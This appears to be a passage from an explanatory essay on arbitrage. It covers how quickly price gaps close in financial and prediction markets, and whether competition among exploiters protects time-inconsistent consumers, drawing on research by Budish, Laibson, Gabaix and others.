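Traders remove some inconsistent prices within thousandths of a second and leave others in place for decades. The speed depends much more on whether a trader can buy the cheap side, sell the expensive side and get the money back soon than on the size of the gap. In 2000, share prices implied that most of an American technology company was worth minus $22 billion, and the anomaly lasted for months. A few years later, trading firms were paying for faster cables between Chicago and New York to catch gaps worth a few dollars per contract.

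### A race between Chicago and New York

People commonly invest in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, in two ways. In Chicago, they trade futures contracts, which fix a price today for a trade at a later date. In New York, they trade shares in a fund that holds the companies' stock. After an adjustment for interest and dividends, the two prices should move together. But if a large order pushes up the futures price, the fund briefly stays at its old price, and a quick trader can sell the future and buy the fund.

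Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured how long these arbitrage opportunities lasted. According to the Richmond Fed's summary of their results, the median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit from each opportunity stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded, or $4 per futures contract.

The profit depends on how far the futures price jumps before the fund follows, and faster traders don't make those jumps smaller, so the profit didn't shrink. In 2010, a company opened a $300 million cable that cut the round trip between the two cities by about 3 milliseconds. Traders without access to it started losing races. Competition closed each gap sooner, but new gaps were just as likely to appear when the market moved.

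Even unlimited spending on cables wouldn't remove the gaps, since light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel between the cities. Budish and his co-authors propose that exchanges instead collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them all at a single price, so that being a few milliseconds faster would rarely matter.

Firms also race within a single exchange. When news makes a posted price out of date, the trader who posted it tries to cancel while others try to trade at it. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) studied these races using the messages that traders send to a stock exchange. The messages include failed attempts, so they show who lost each race as well as who won. Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large companies listed in London, had about one race a minute, and the races most often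 lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

The average race was worth only about half a tick, a tick being the smallest amount by which a price can change. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are together worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. In their data, six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses.

### Three currencies

Exchange rates give a simple test of consistency because any two of them imply a third. If a euro costs $1.10 and a dollar costs 150 yen, a euro should cost 165 yen. If a bank pays 165.5 yen instead, a trader can turn $1 million into 909,091 euros, sell those for about 150.45 million yen, and change the yen back into $1,003,030. These trades help close the gap by pushing up the price of euros in dollars and of dollars in yen, and pushing down the price of euros in yen.

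Gaps are much smaller in prices at which traders could actually have dealt, which Daniel Fenn and colleagues examined in a 2009 paper. In their 2005 data, about 60% of the gaps lasted a second or less and 95% lasted five seconds or less. Most were worth less than $100 on a trade of $1 million. The number of gaps also fell over the following years.

Profiting from a gap was harder than spotting it, because a trader has to complete all three exchanges. If another trader takes one of the prices first, the remaining trades may lose more than the gap would have earned. Fenn and colleagues simulated this and concluded that a trader would have to beat competitors to the prices unrealistically often to make money over a long period.

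*Rational Limits to Arbitrage* (Zigrand, 2001) shows that this kind of uncertainty can keep prices inconsistent even if every trader is rational. In the model, traders must place orders before they know the prices, and an order for one asset can't depend on the price of another. For example, a trader can't ask to buy Apple shares only if Microsoft shares reach a certain price. Each order makes sense given what the trader knows, but the resulting prices can still allow arbitrage.

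### Yes and no on Polymarket

Prediction markets resemble the betting firm with two desks. On Polymarket, an online exchange that records trades on a blockchain, a YES contract pays $1 if an event happens and a NO contract pays $1 if it doesn't. Together they pay $1 either way, so the pair should cost $1.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimated that traders made $39.6 million from inconsistent prices on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. About $10.6 million came from trading both sides of a single contract, about $29.0 million from events with several possible outcomes, and less than $0.1 million from pairs of related events. The most successful account made $2.0 million.

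These figures probably overstate how inconsistent the prices were, because the study treats everything an account bought within about an hour as one trade. Suppose a trader buys YES on a football team for 0.55, the team scores, and half an hour later the trader buys NO for 0.30. The pair cost 0.85 and will pay 1, but the prices of YES and NO may have added up to 1 the whole time, with the trader making a bet that went well and then locking in the gain.

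Polymarket's design makes this explanation likely for single contracts. It keeps one list of orders for both sides, so an offer to buy YES at 0.40 also appears as an offer to sell NO at 0.60. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, checked 308 million messages from one week in May 2026. They found 20 mismatches between the two sides, which they attribute to errors in the data feed. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, examined 3,042 contracts on basketball games and found seven price gaps that traders could have exploited. The gaps had a median length of 3.6 seconds, about the interval between the researchers' price checks.

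Gebele and colleagues also recalculated the profits for the year that Saguillo and colleagues studied. They left out single contracts and counted a profit only if the trader completed the purchases within minutes or, for some trades, seconds. Their total was $291,424, about 1% of the $29.0 million that the earlier study attributed to events with several outcomes.

### Why some gaps on Polymarket close faster

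When an event has several outcomes, each outcome has its own contract and orders, so nothing automatically keeps the prices consistent. Suppose Reid, Shah and Tate are the only candidates in an election, and their YES contracts trade at 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. The prices add up to 1.05, although only one candidate can win.

A trader can buy NO on Reid for $0.55 and NO on Shah for $0.65, a total of $1.20. Together, the two contracts pay $1 if Reid or Shah wins and $2 if Tate wins. A dollar in cash plus a YES contract on Tate pays the same, and Polymarket has a converter that exchanges the first package for the second at any time before the result. The trader converts the two NO contracts, sells the Tate contract for $0.25 and ends up with $1.25. The profit is $0.05, and the money is immediately available for another trade.

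Now suppose the three YES prices add up to $0.99. Buying all three guarantees $1, but the converter doesn't work in this direction, so the trader has to wait for the result. If the election is six months away and a bank pays 4% a year, the trader would earn about 1% on the contracts but 2% at the bank, so the gap isn't worth closing.

In sampled hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues counted 2,098 gaps that traders couldn't close with the converter and only 36 that they could. Under Polymarket's earlier trading system, which had no converter, gaps in the two directions were about equally common. The earlier market was also smaller and worked differently, so the converter may not account for the whole change.

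Of the 624 gaps whose length the researchers examined, 366 lasted more than 50 minutes. Among the others, the median length was 16 seconds for gaps outside the converter's reach and 8 seconds for gaps within it, but the second group had only five gaps.

Where traders can use the converter, their median profit per conversion has shrunk. It was about $1 until July 2024, about $0.20 in late 2024 and 2025, and about $0.08 in early 2026. More competition would produce this pattern, though changes in the kinds of events people bet on could also have contributed.

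Some price gaps last because the possible profit is too small to attract traders. A basketball team that wins by at least two points has also won the game, so a contract on the larger win should never cost more than a contract on any win. Cheng and colleagues found 290 violations of this rule in 173 games. During play, the violations lasted a median of 16 seconds, and the median return was about 1%. But in 77% of cases, the trade was limited to an average of about 15 contracts, so a 1% return would yield a profit of roughly 15 cents.

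### The same event on two exchanges

Prices agree less well when traders have to use two exchanges. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) matched contracts from ten prediction markets and compared prices on seven of them. Even for the most heavily traded pairs, prices typically differed by 2–4% after trading costs. For many pairs, the gap lasted for almost the whole time both contracts were open.

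Before election night in 2024, the prices of contracts on a Trump victory differed by about 3 cents on average, and sometimes by as much as 7 cents, between Polymarket and Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. A trader could buy YES on one and NO on the other, but had to pay for both in full and wait for them to settle, because neither exchange would accept the other's contract as security.

The contracts also weren't quite identical. Polymarket's depended on media organisations declaring a winner, while Kalshi's depended on who was inaugurated in January. In another case, both exchanges offered contracts on the day's highest temperature in New York, but Kalshi used a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used one at LaGuardia Airport. Someone who bought opposite sides of those two contracts could have lost both bets.

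Some of these gaps were large enough to make the wait profitable. Gebele and Matthes simulated a trader who, starting in 2022, always chose the pair of contracts with the highest annual return and held it to the end. The trader gained 1,219% after estimated costs, from 15 trades over 800 days. A real trader would have had to find the matching contracts without a research team's help, and might have moved the prices by buying them.

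Price gaps between prediction markets and conventional ones can close faster. *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (2026) compares the prices of three Polymarket contracts on the price of bitcoin with those implied by bitcoin options. The gap took about four hours to halve. But the comparison relies on a standard formula for option prices, so part of the gap may come from the formula.

The price of a combined bet can also be inconsistent with the prices of its parts. Kalshi offers bets that pay only if several teams all win. If three games are independent and each team has a 50% chance of winning, the combined bet should cost 12.5% of its payout. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that these bets cost more than the prices of the separate games imply, and that the excess grows with the number of games. A trader who sold the combined bet and bought the separate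 ones would still face some risk, especially if the games took place at the same time.

### Shares that nobody could borrow

In March 2000, the network equipment company 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, its handheld computer subsidiary. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, so the Palm shares due on each 3Com share were worth about $145. But 3Com closed at $81.81. A Chicago Booth summary of the case puts the implied value of 3Com's other assets at minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total.

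Anyone who wanted Palm shares could have got them more cheaply by buying 3Com shares. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times pointed out the mispricing the next day, but it lasted for months.

To profit from the gap, a trader had to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, which means borrowing Palm shares, selling them and returning them later. Few Palm shares were on the market, and most of their owners weren't lending them. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, found that short selling was expensive or impossible in this and similar cases from 1998 to 2000. Traders who thought Palm's price absurd could refuse to buy but couldn't push the price down, so it reflected the views of people still willing to buy. The gap narrowed as more shares became available to borrow, and 3Com distributed its remaining Palm shares in July.

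### Borrowing dollars through yen

An inconsistency in the currency market has lasted much longer. Suppose a bank can borrow or lend for a year at 4% in dollars and 0.5% in yen, and a dollar costs 150 yen. The bank can also agree today on a price for exchanging yen for dollars in a year. If that price is about 144.95 yen per dollar, exchanging dollars for yen, lending the yen, and exchanging the proceeds back earns the same as lending the dollars. Economists call this equality covered interest parity.

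Now suppose the agreed price is 144.60. The bank borrows $1 million, changes it into 150 million yen and lends that at 0.5%, which gives it 150.75 million yen after a year. At the agreed price, this buys about $1,042,500. The bank repays $1,040,000 and keeps $2,500. It faces no exchange-rate risk, since it fixed both rates at the start.

Before 2008, gaps like this were close to zero for the major currencies. They grew very large during the financial crisis and never fully closed afterward. Wenxin Du, Alexander Tepper and Adrien Verdelhan showed in 2018 that neither trading costs nor default risk could explain them. In March 2020 the gaps widened sharply again, until the Federal Reserve lent dollars to other central banks.

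Regulation explains part of this. After the crisis, regulators required banks to fund a minimum share of all their assets with shareholders' money, even if the assets carry little risk. If the share is 5%, the trade above uses $50,000 of shareholders' money to earn $2,500, a return of 5%. A bank whose shareholders expect 10% will turn down the trade.

Du, Tepper and Verdelhan found evidence for this at the ends of quarters, when some banks' holdings determine their regulatory ratios. After the crisis, the gap in short-term contracts jumped when the contracts would appear in quarter-end reports. Holding the trade on the books became more expensive on those dates, even though its risk hadn't changed.

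### How a correct trade can lose money

Banks mostly trade with their own and borrowed money, but many arbitrageurs invest clients' money. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed that relying on clients' money can force arbitrageurs to abandon a correct trade when its expected profit is highest.

Suppose two companies will merge in two years, and a share in either will become one share in the new company. One trades at $90 and the other at $100. A fund with $10 million of its clients' money buys 200,000 of the cheaper shares and sells 200,000 of the more expensive ones short. When the companies merge, it will gain $10 on each pair of shares, or $2 million. Its broker requires it to hold at least $35 of capital for each pair.

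After a year, enthusiastic buyers have widened the gap from $10 to $25. The fund has lost $15 a pair on paper, or $3 million, which leaves it with $7 million, just enough to satisfy the broker. The trade is also better than before, because each pair will now gain $25 over the remaining year.

But the clients see a loss of 30%. They can't easily tell whether the manager is right and unlucky or wrong, and they withdraw half of the remaining money. The fund now has $3.5 million, which supports only 100,000 pairs, so it has to close the other half of its position at a loss.

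| Stage | Gap per pair | Pairs held | Money in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 | 200,000 | $10.0 million |
| After one year | $25 | 200,000 | $7.0 million |
| After the withdrawals | $25 | 100,000 | $3.5 million |
| After the merger | $0 | 0 | $6.0 million |

When the companies merge, the remaining pairs gain $2.5 million. The clients end up with $9.5 million, including what they withdrew. They would have had $12 million if they had withdrawn nothing.

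To close its position, the fund has to sell the cheap shares and buy back the expensive ones, which widens the gap further. Other funds with the same trade then report losses, and their clients may leave too. Arbitrageurs can therefore have the least money when prices are most inconsistent. A cautious manager will expect this and hold a smaller position from the start, which leaves more of the gap open even when markets are calm.

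### Royal Dutch and Shell

The oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell Transport agreed in 1907 to combine their businesses, with 60% of the income going to Royal Dutch and 40% to Shell. Royal Dutch as a whole should therefore have been worth 1.5 times as much as Shell. In 1999, Kenneth Froot and Emil Dabora reported that since 1980 Royal Dutch had traded between about 35% below and about 15% above that value. Royal Dutch shares tended to move with the American stock market and Shell shares with the British one, which suggests that local investors' moods affected each price.

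Traders could borrow both companies' shares, so they did not face the main obstacle in the Palm case. But the companies had set no date for a merger, and traders did not know when the gap would close or how much wider it would get first.

In 1997, when Royal Dutch was about 8–10% too expensive relative to Shell, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management bought Shell and sold Royal Dutch short in a position totalling $2.3 billion. By the autumn of 1998 the gap had widened to about 22%. The fund was losing heavily on other trades and had to close the position at a loss. Its clients couldn't easily withdraw their money, so the pressure to close came from those losses and from its lenders. The gap disappeared for good in 2005, when the two companies merged.

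### Patterns in share returns

Researchers have also found many patterns that predict which shares will do well. For example, shares that have risen over the past year have tended to keep rising for some months. Trading on such a pattern can lose money, so it isn't arbitrage, but it shows how traders respond when someone publishes a profitable idea.

David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff's 2016 study examined 97 published patterns in American share returns. Compared with the original researchers' data, average returns from these patterns were 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first fall probably occurred in part because some of the original results were due to chance. The further fall suggests that investors read the research and traded on it. Returns fell less in shares that were costly or risky to trade, as limits to arbitrage would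 predict.

Traders in other countries may have responded less. In a 2020 study of 39 stock markets, Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States.

### Consistent prices without consistent people

A price gap can close without anyone's preferences changing. The betting firm's two desks could raise their prices until no pair of tickets was worth buying and still disagree about the weather.

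Arbitrage can change the relation between two prices while the people who caused the inconsistency go on making the same choices elsewhere. The merger of Royal Dutch and Shell left investors with one share to trade, but it didn't require American and British investors to agree about its value. People who paid $95.06 for Palm could keep their opinion of handheld computers after 3Com distributed its Palm shares.

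### What predicts speed?

| Inconsistency | Typical size | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date prices of FTSE 100 shares | Half a tick | Most often 5–10 millionths of a second | A trade or a cancellation |
| S&P 500 future and fund | 0.08 index points | Median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011 | Fast traders |
| Three exchange rates, 2005 | Less than 0.01% | Usually a second or less | Trades and new quotes |
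| Basketball contracts on Polymarket, 2026 | About 1% | Median of 16 seconds during games | New quotes |
| Polymarket events with several outcomes, 2026 | Varied | Over 50 minutes in 366 of 624 cases | Not established |
| Polymarket bitcoin contracts and options | Varied | About four hours to halve | Probably slow movement of money |
| One event on two prediction markets | 2–4% | Often as long as both contracts were open | The result of the event |
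| 3Com and Palm, 2000 | $63 a share at first | Months | More Palm shares to borrow |
| Covered interest parity | Near zero before 2008, much larger in crises | Years | Only partly closed |
| Royal Dutch and Shell | 35% below to 15% above the correct ratio | Decades | The 2005 merger |
| Patterns in American share returns | 58% lower after publication | Years | Only partly closed, probably by traders |

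Price gaps close fastest when both sides of the trade will certainly pay the same, a trader can deal in both almost at once, and the money comes back quickly. They last when a trader has to borrow scarce shares, tie up money until a distant or unknown date, or rely on clients and lenders who may withdraw their money before then. Publicity helps only if traders can act on what they read. It reduced the returns from trading on patterns in American shares but did little to close the price gap for Palm.

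Most of these comparisons are between very different markets, and researchers tend to study gaps that are unusually clear or persistent. Polymarket offers a better comparison because the same traders face both kinds of gap on the same exchange. Gebele and colleagues have built a prototype converter that works in the missing direction. If Polymarket adopted it, and if how quickly traders get their money back matters as much as it seems to, the gaps that now often last more than 50 minutes should become rarer and shorter.

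## Does competition between exploiters punish an incoherent trader or protect it?

When several traders compete to profit from one person's inconsistency, each has to offer better terms than the others, and the person may lose nothing. In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) gives the example of someone who wrongly believes that an apple will save his life. He may value it at $10 million, but he'll pay the ordinary price, because a seller who asked for more would lose the sale to another. But if he believes that only one farm's apples will save him, that farmer can charge him a fortune.

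Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a similar result for people whose preferences change over time. They showed that, for a broad class of preferences, no consumer falls victim to a money pump, which they call a Dutch book, in a competitive equilibrium, where prices balance supply and demand and no trader can influence them. A monopolist, however, could use a money pump on the same consumer.

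### One trader and a naive consumer

In Laibson's example, a consumer starts with 3 units of food for day one, 2 for day two and 1 for day three. On any day, she gives each later day half as much weight as the present one, which economists call present bias. On day one she ranks plans by

U₁ = ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁ is the food she eats on day one, and so on. On day two she ranks what is left by

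U₂ = ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

So on day one she wants to eat equal amounts on days two and three, but when day two arrives, she wants to eat twice as much that day as on day three. She is also naive, meaning that she doesn't expect to change her mind. The board that approved a project and cancelled it a year later had much the same kind of preferences.

Suppose she can deal with only one trader. The trader offers to replace her food with 2.91 units for day one and 1.46 for each of the other days. By her day-one ranking, this is exactly as good as what she has (both plans have a utility of about 1.445), so she accepts, and he keeps 0.17 units. On day two, he offers 1.84 units for that day and 0.92 for the next in exchange for the 1.46 she has for each. By her new ranking, this is also exactly as good as what she has, so she accepts, and he keeps another 0.16 units.

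| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| One trader, after the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| One trader, after the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
| Competing traders, after the first trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Competing traders, after the second trade | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

She ends up with less food on each day. Economists call a consumer sophisticated if she can predict her own behaviour. A sophisticated consumer with the same preferences would have refused the first offer, because she would have known that it led to 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, which has a utility of only 1.33 on day one. Laibson shows that the monopolist can't take anything from a sophisticated consumer.

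### Several traders

Suppose several traders can move food between days at no cost. If one offers the naive consumer 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units for the three days, another can offer slightly more and still profit. They outbid one another until no profit remains and she gets 3, 1.5 and 1.5. On day two they bid again, and she gets 2 units for that day and 1 for the next. She has changed her mind and traded twice, and she ends up with exactly the allocation she started with.

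In general, when prices are known and fixed, competing traders give her goods worth as much as the goods she hands over. If she finished with less food on one day and no more on any other, it would be worth less in total than what she started with, so she must have thrown some away.

The theorem requires time-separable preferences, meaning that utility is a sum of one term for each day, as in the formulas above. How much she wants to eat on day two then doesn't depend on what she ate on day one. So she never has a reason to throw food away, because she can always eat it today without changing what she'll want tomorrow.

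Without separability, she may have a reason to throw food away. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, describe a counterexample from Laibson and Yariv's paper. On day one, the consumer cares only about what she will eat on day three. On day two, she maximises ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where α is between zero and one. Suppose α is one-half, food costs the same on every day, and she starts with one unit for day three. If she carries the whole unit into day two, she'll exchange it all for food that day and have nothing on day three. If she carries only half a unit, she'll leave it alone. A sophisticated consumer would therefore throw half her food away on day one. Eating that half on day one instead would make her want more food on day two.

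### Prices that move predictably

The assumption of fixed prices also matters. Suppose everyone has the same food and preferences as the naive consumer, and nobody can move food between days. On day one, at a price of one for one, everyone would want to trade day-two food for day-three food, and nobody would take the other side. The price of day-three food would have to rise until one unit cost two units of day-two food. By day two, everyone would care more about eating that day, and the price would fall to one for one.

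An outsider who foresees this could trade a little day-three food for twice as much day-two food on day one, then buy the day-three food back on day two with half of what she received. Selden and Wei find similar price changes in an economy of identical naive consumers. If several outsiders noticed, their trades would push the two prices together and the consumers would lose less, but this requires someone to be less naive than the rest.

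The theorem also applies only where an equilibrium exists. Gabrieli and Ghosal show that one may not exist when preferences are inconsistent over time, even in a simple three-period economy.

### When trading costs money

Competition between exploiters can bring their profits down to zero, but it can't remove the costs of trading. In an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading has a cost, Dutch books are plausible only if people misjudge their own future behaviour.

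Suppose traders keep 0.04 units of food from each trade with the naive consumer, just enough to cover their expenses. She starts with 3, 2 and 1 units for days one, two and three. On day one she exchanges these for 2.98, 1.49 and 1.49. On day two she exchanges the remaining 1.49 and 1.49 for 1.96 and 0.98. She ends up with less food on every day than she started with, although no trader has made a profit. A sophisticated consumer would foresee that the second trade would undo the first, so she would not trade and would keep the 0.08 units.

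### How an inconsistent consumer can look consistent

Selden and Wei give a different condition that also rules out Dutch books in a competitive market. They call a consumer effectively consistent if she would consume the same amounts whether naive or sophisticated, and a single, unchanging utility function would also lead to those amounts. This can hold even if her preferences aren't time-separable.

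The consumer in Laibson's example meets this condition. Selden and Wei's formula gives her the utility function

ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃.

At equal prices, someone who maximised this function with 6 units of food would eat a half, a third and a sixth of it on the three days, or 3, 2 and 1 units. An observer who saw only what she ate would have no reason to think she had changed her mind. Selden and Wei point out that a consumer like this is still vulnerable to a carefully chosen series of trades, as the monopolist showed.

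Asset prices can also hide inconsistency. In the model in *Looking for Evidence of Time-Inconsistent Preferences in Asset Market Data* (Kocherlakota, 2001), arbitrage prevents the prices of resellable assets from revealing whether people's preferences are consistent over time. The prices of assets that people must hold to maturity are more informative, because people will pay more than the present value of such an asset's payments only if they want to stop themselves from spending the money early.

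### Trades that make every self worse off

A consumer who escapes a Dutch book may still regret trading. Laibson changes the starting amounts to 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units on days one, two and three. At one-for-one prices, the naive consumer again trades to 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and then to 3, 2 and 1. She has gained half a unit on day one and lost half a unit on day three, so this is not a Dutch book. But by her preferences on each of the three days, she is worse off than if she had not traded.

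| Judged on | Utility of 2.5, 2, 1.5 | Utility of 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Day 2 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Day 3 | 0.41 | 0 |

Foresight doesn't help here. A sophisticated consumer knows that she'll trade on day two whatever she does on day one. If she kept her 2.5 units for day one, she would end up with 2.5, 2.33 and 1.17, a utility of only 1.42 on day one. She therefore makes the same trades and would have been better off with the market closed.

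A market could solve the problem by selling her a commitment contract that stops her from trading on day two. Laibson notes that she would buy one only if she knew she needed it, and that it would have to allow for unexpected events. The contract would fail if another trader could help her get out of it.

### Contracts that tempt the customer

Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, show how a firm can write a contract that profits from a consumer's change of mind. Their naive consumer has a total income of 1 over three periods. The firm offers her 0.30 in the first period and a choice in the second. She can take nothing and receive 1.85 in the third period, or take 0.30 and receive only 0.09 in the third. She signs because she expects to wait. When the second period comes, she takes the money, and the firm keeps 0.32 of her income.

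If firms compete for her, they have to give this profit back in better terms, but she still mispredicts her own choice. The firms still include both options because she expects to choose the generous one, and a contract without it would look worse to her.

Gottlieb and Zhang conclude that the consumer's loss from this, judged by her long-run preferences, shrinks towards zero as the contract gets longer. In each period she puts off the sacrifice until the next, so only the last period of a long contract is badly distorted. Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023) published a corrigendum, and later work cites both papers for this conclusion. It also holds when the firm has all the bargaining power, but the firm then takes so much that the consumer would have been better off without the contract.

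An incoherent trader benefits when lenders compete to sign her up, but loses if they can go on competing after she has signed. If she can hold contracts with several firms at once, as people do with credit cards, a second lender will advance the money that the first contract was supposed to keep out of her reach. Making the contracts longer does not remove the loss.

Penalty clauses alone don't show that a lender is exploiting borrowers. Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi explained them with a 2010 model in which borrowers expect to repay early on good terms, then repay late and pay a penalty. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, found similar contracts in a model where borrowers have consistent preferences. The borrowers' patience varies at random, and the contracts charge less patient borrowers for spending early even if everyone predicts this correctly.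 In that model, a regulator with no more information than the lenders couldn't make the borrowers better off.

### Trading in a worthless asset

The consumers in Laibson and Yariv's model may misjudge their own future behaviour, but they know what they are buying. Rubinstein and Spiegler's *Money Pumps in the Market* (2008) studies people who ask one previous buyer of a lottery how it turned out, and buy it if that person did well.

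Suppose a ticket costs $5 and has a 10% chance of paying $20. A buyer loses $3 on average, but if people decide by asking one past buyer, one in ten will ask a winner and buy a ticket. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit such people through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. Since the asset never pays anything, one trader can profit only if another loses. In an earlier version of the paper (2006), they added that the market limits how much people can lose this way. Laibson and Yariv's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that people know future prices, and nobody who knew them would pay for an asset that was about to become worthless.

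### Why banks don't warn their rivals' customers

Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) shows why a firm can fail to win customers by telling them that its rivals are exploiting them, even if advertising is free.

Suppose it costs a bank $100 a year to run an account. Banks also charge each customer $90 a year in fees for things like letting the balance fall too low, which add nothing to the banks' costs. (Laibson gives $90 as what a typical account holder pays.) Two-thirds of customers don't think about the fees when they choose a bank. The others avoid the fees by watching their balances, a nuisance they would pay $30 a year to be rid of.

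The fees bring in an average of $60 per customer, so competing banks can charge as little as $40 for the account itself and still break even. Customers who overlook the fees pay $130 in total. Those who avoid them pay $40 and go to $30 worth of trouble, so the account effectively costs them $70.

Now a new bank charges $100 with no fees and explains its rivals' fees to everyone. Customers who were paying $130 don't switch, because they can now stay where they are and avoid the fees by watching their balances, at a cost of only $70. The new bank gains no customers, and the old banks lose $60 a year on each person it has educated. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

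As more customers learn to avoid the fees, banks have to charge more for the account. If only a third of customers overlook them, the account costs $70, and a careful customer's total cost is $100, the same as at the new bank. In general, hiding a fee can survive competition if the share of customers who overlook it is greater than the cost of avoiding it divided by the fee, which here is $30/$90, or one third. Below that share, there is an equilibrium in which banks advertise the fee and cut it to $30, so nobody bothers to avoid it.

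Competition removes the banks' profits in this example, but the customers who overlook the fees still pay $30 more than their accounts cost to run. Careful customers receive part of that money as a cheaper account, and the rest makes up for the nuisance of watching their balances. Some customers eventually learn about a fee, but new customers arrive and banks introduce new fees.

Some evidence suggests that people overlook such charges. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey for the UK Treasury in which about half of respondents said they had no idea what their bank charged for common services. Laibson reports an experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran 80 auctions on eBay. Sellers received an average of $7.54 when shipping was free and $10.14, including shipping, when it cost $3.99. If bidders had fully allowed for the charge, they would have bid $3.99 less, and the two totals would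 have been equal.

### How many competitors are enough?

Adding more sellers may do little to protect confused customers. Laibson describes a model in which customers misjudge each product's value by a random amount and choose the product that seems best. The effect of competition depends on how these errors are distributed. If all errors up to some maximum are equally likely, several products in a market with many sellers will have errors near the maximum, and a small price cut is enough to win a customer from one of them. Going from 10 sellers to a million then reduces the gap between price and cost by a factor of 100,000.

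If the errors follow a bell curve, they have no maximum size, and the product that seems best will usually seem noticeably better than the second-best, even when there are many products. Here the same increase in the number of sellers reduces the gap by only about two-thirds. Sellers in such a market have a reason to keep their products confusing, since their profit on each sale is proportional to the size of the errors.

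### Where exploitation exerts the most pressure

Exploitation can push people towards coherence only if they lose enough for the loss to matter. Competition between exploiters tends to make the loss smaller. The naive consumer loses 0.33 units, or nearly 6% of her food, to a single trader. She loses 0.08 if competing traders charge only their costs, and nothing if trade is free. With no loss to learn from, she can go on changing her mind indefinitely.

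Similarly, the manufacturer with circular preferences among its suppliers lost money on each swap because it could deal with only one broker. A second broker would have charged less for the same swaps, and with enough brokers the manufacturer could have made the full circle of swaps for little more than the cost of the paperwork.

The pressure to become consistent should therefore be strongest where an exploiter faces little competition, such as when it is the sole supplier or a dealer whose clients have nowhere else to go. Losses are less likely to make people consistent in markets where many traders compete to close price gaps. The bank customers are an exception, because they lose money despite competition and would each save $60 a year by paying attention to the fees. But no bank gains by telling them, so they have to find out for themselves.

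Even strong pressure from a monopolist may not change anyone's preferences. The sophisticated consumer keeps all her food because she knows that on day two she'll want to eat more that day, but she still has that desire when day two comes.

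## Do people and teams become more consistent after being exploited?

In laboratory experiments, people who lose money through an inconsistency usually become more consistent within a few rounds, but it is less clear why. Their preferences may have changed, in which case they should also be more consistent in other decisions, including ones that nobody exploits. Or they may only have learned a rule for answering this experimenter's questions, which may not help them in other settings. Outside the laboratory, they could also stop the losses by refusing to trade, without becoming any more consistent.

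### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Most of these experiments use an inconsistency called preference reversal. In a book extract in Fortune (2025), the economists Richard Thaler and Alex Imas compare it to preferring the coffee at Joe's but paying more for a cup at Bob's.

The experiments use pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The long shot has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. The safer bet pays $3.86 on average and the long shot pays $3.85. Many people choose the safer bet over the long shot but put a higher price on the long shot.

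Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, reported this pattern in three experiments. When their subjects played for real payoffs, 32% of decisions showed it and 5% showed the opposite. They suggested that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and then reducing it too little to allow for the chance of losing.

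The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this work in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), but their results confirmed it. Subjects who received a flat fee priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet. For subjects who played for real money, the figure was 70%.

The mistakes may have cost too little to notice. Glenn Harrison calculated that each inconsistent decision in a similar experiment cost the subject about 0.6 cents on average (discussed in Braga 2003, *Preference Reversal*). Braga thinks the true cost could have been several times higher, since nobody can observe what a bet is worth to someone, but still only a few cents.

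### Pumping a reversal

An experimenter can raise the cost of inconsistency by running a money pump. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. The experimenter sells them the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safer bet, which the person prefers, and then buys that back for $3. The person again holds neither bet, but has lost $2.

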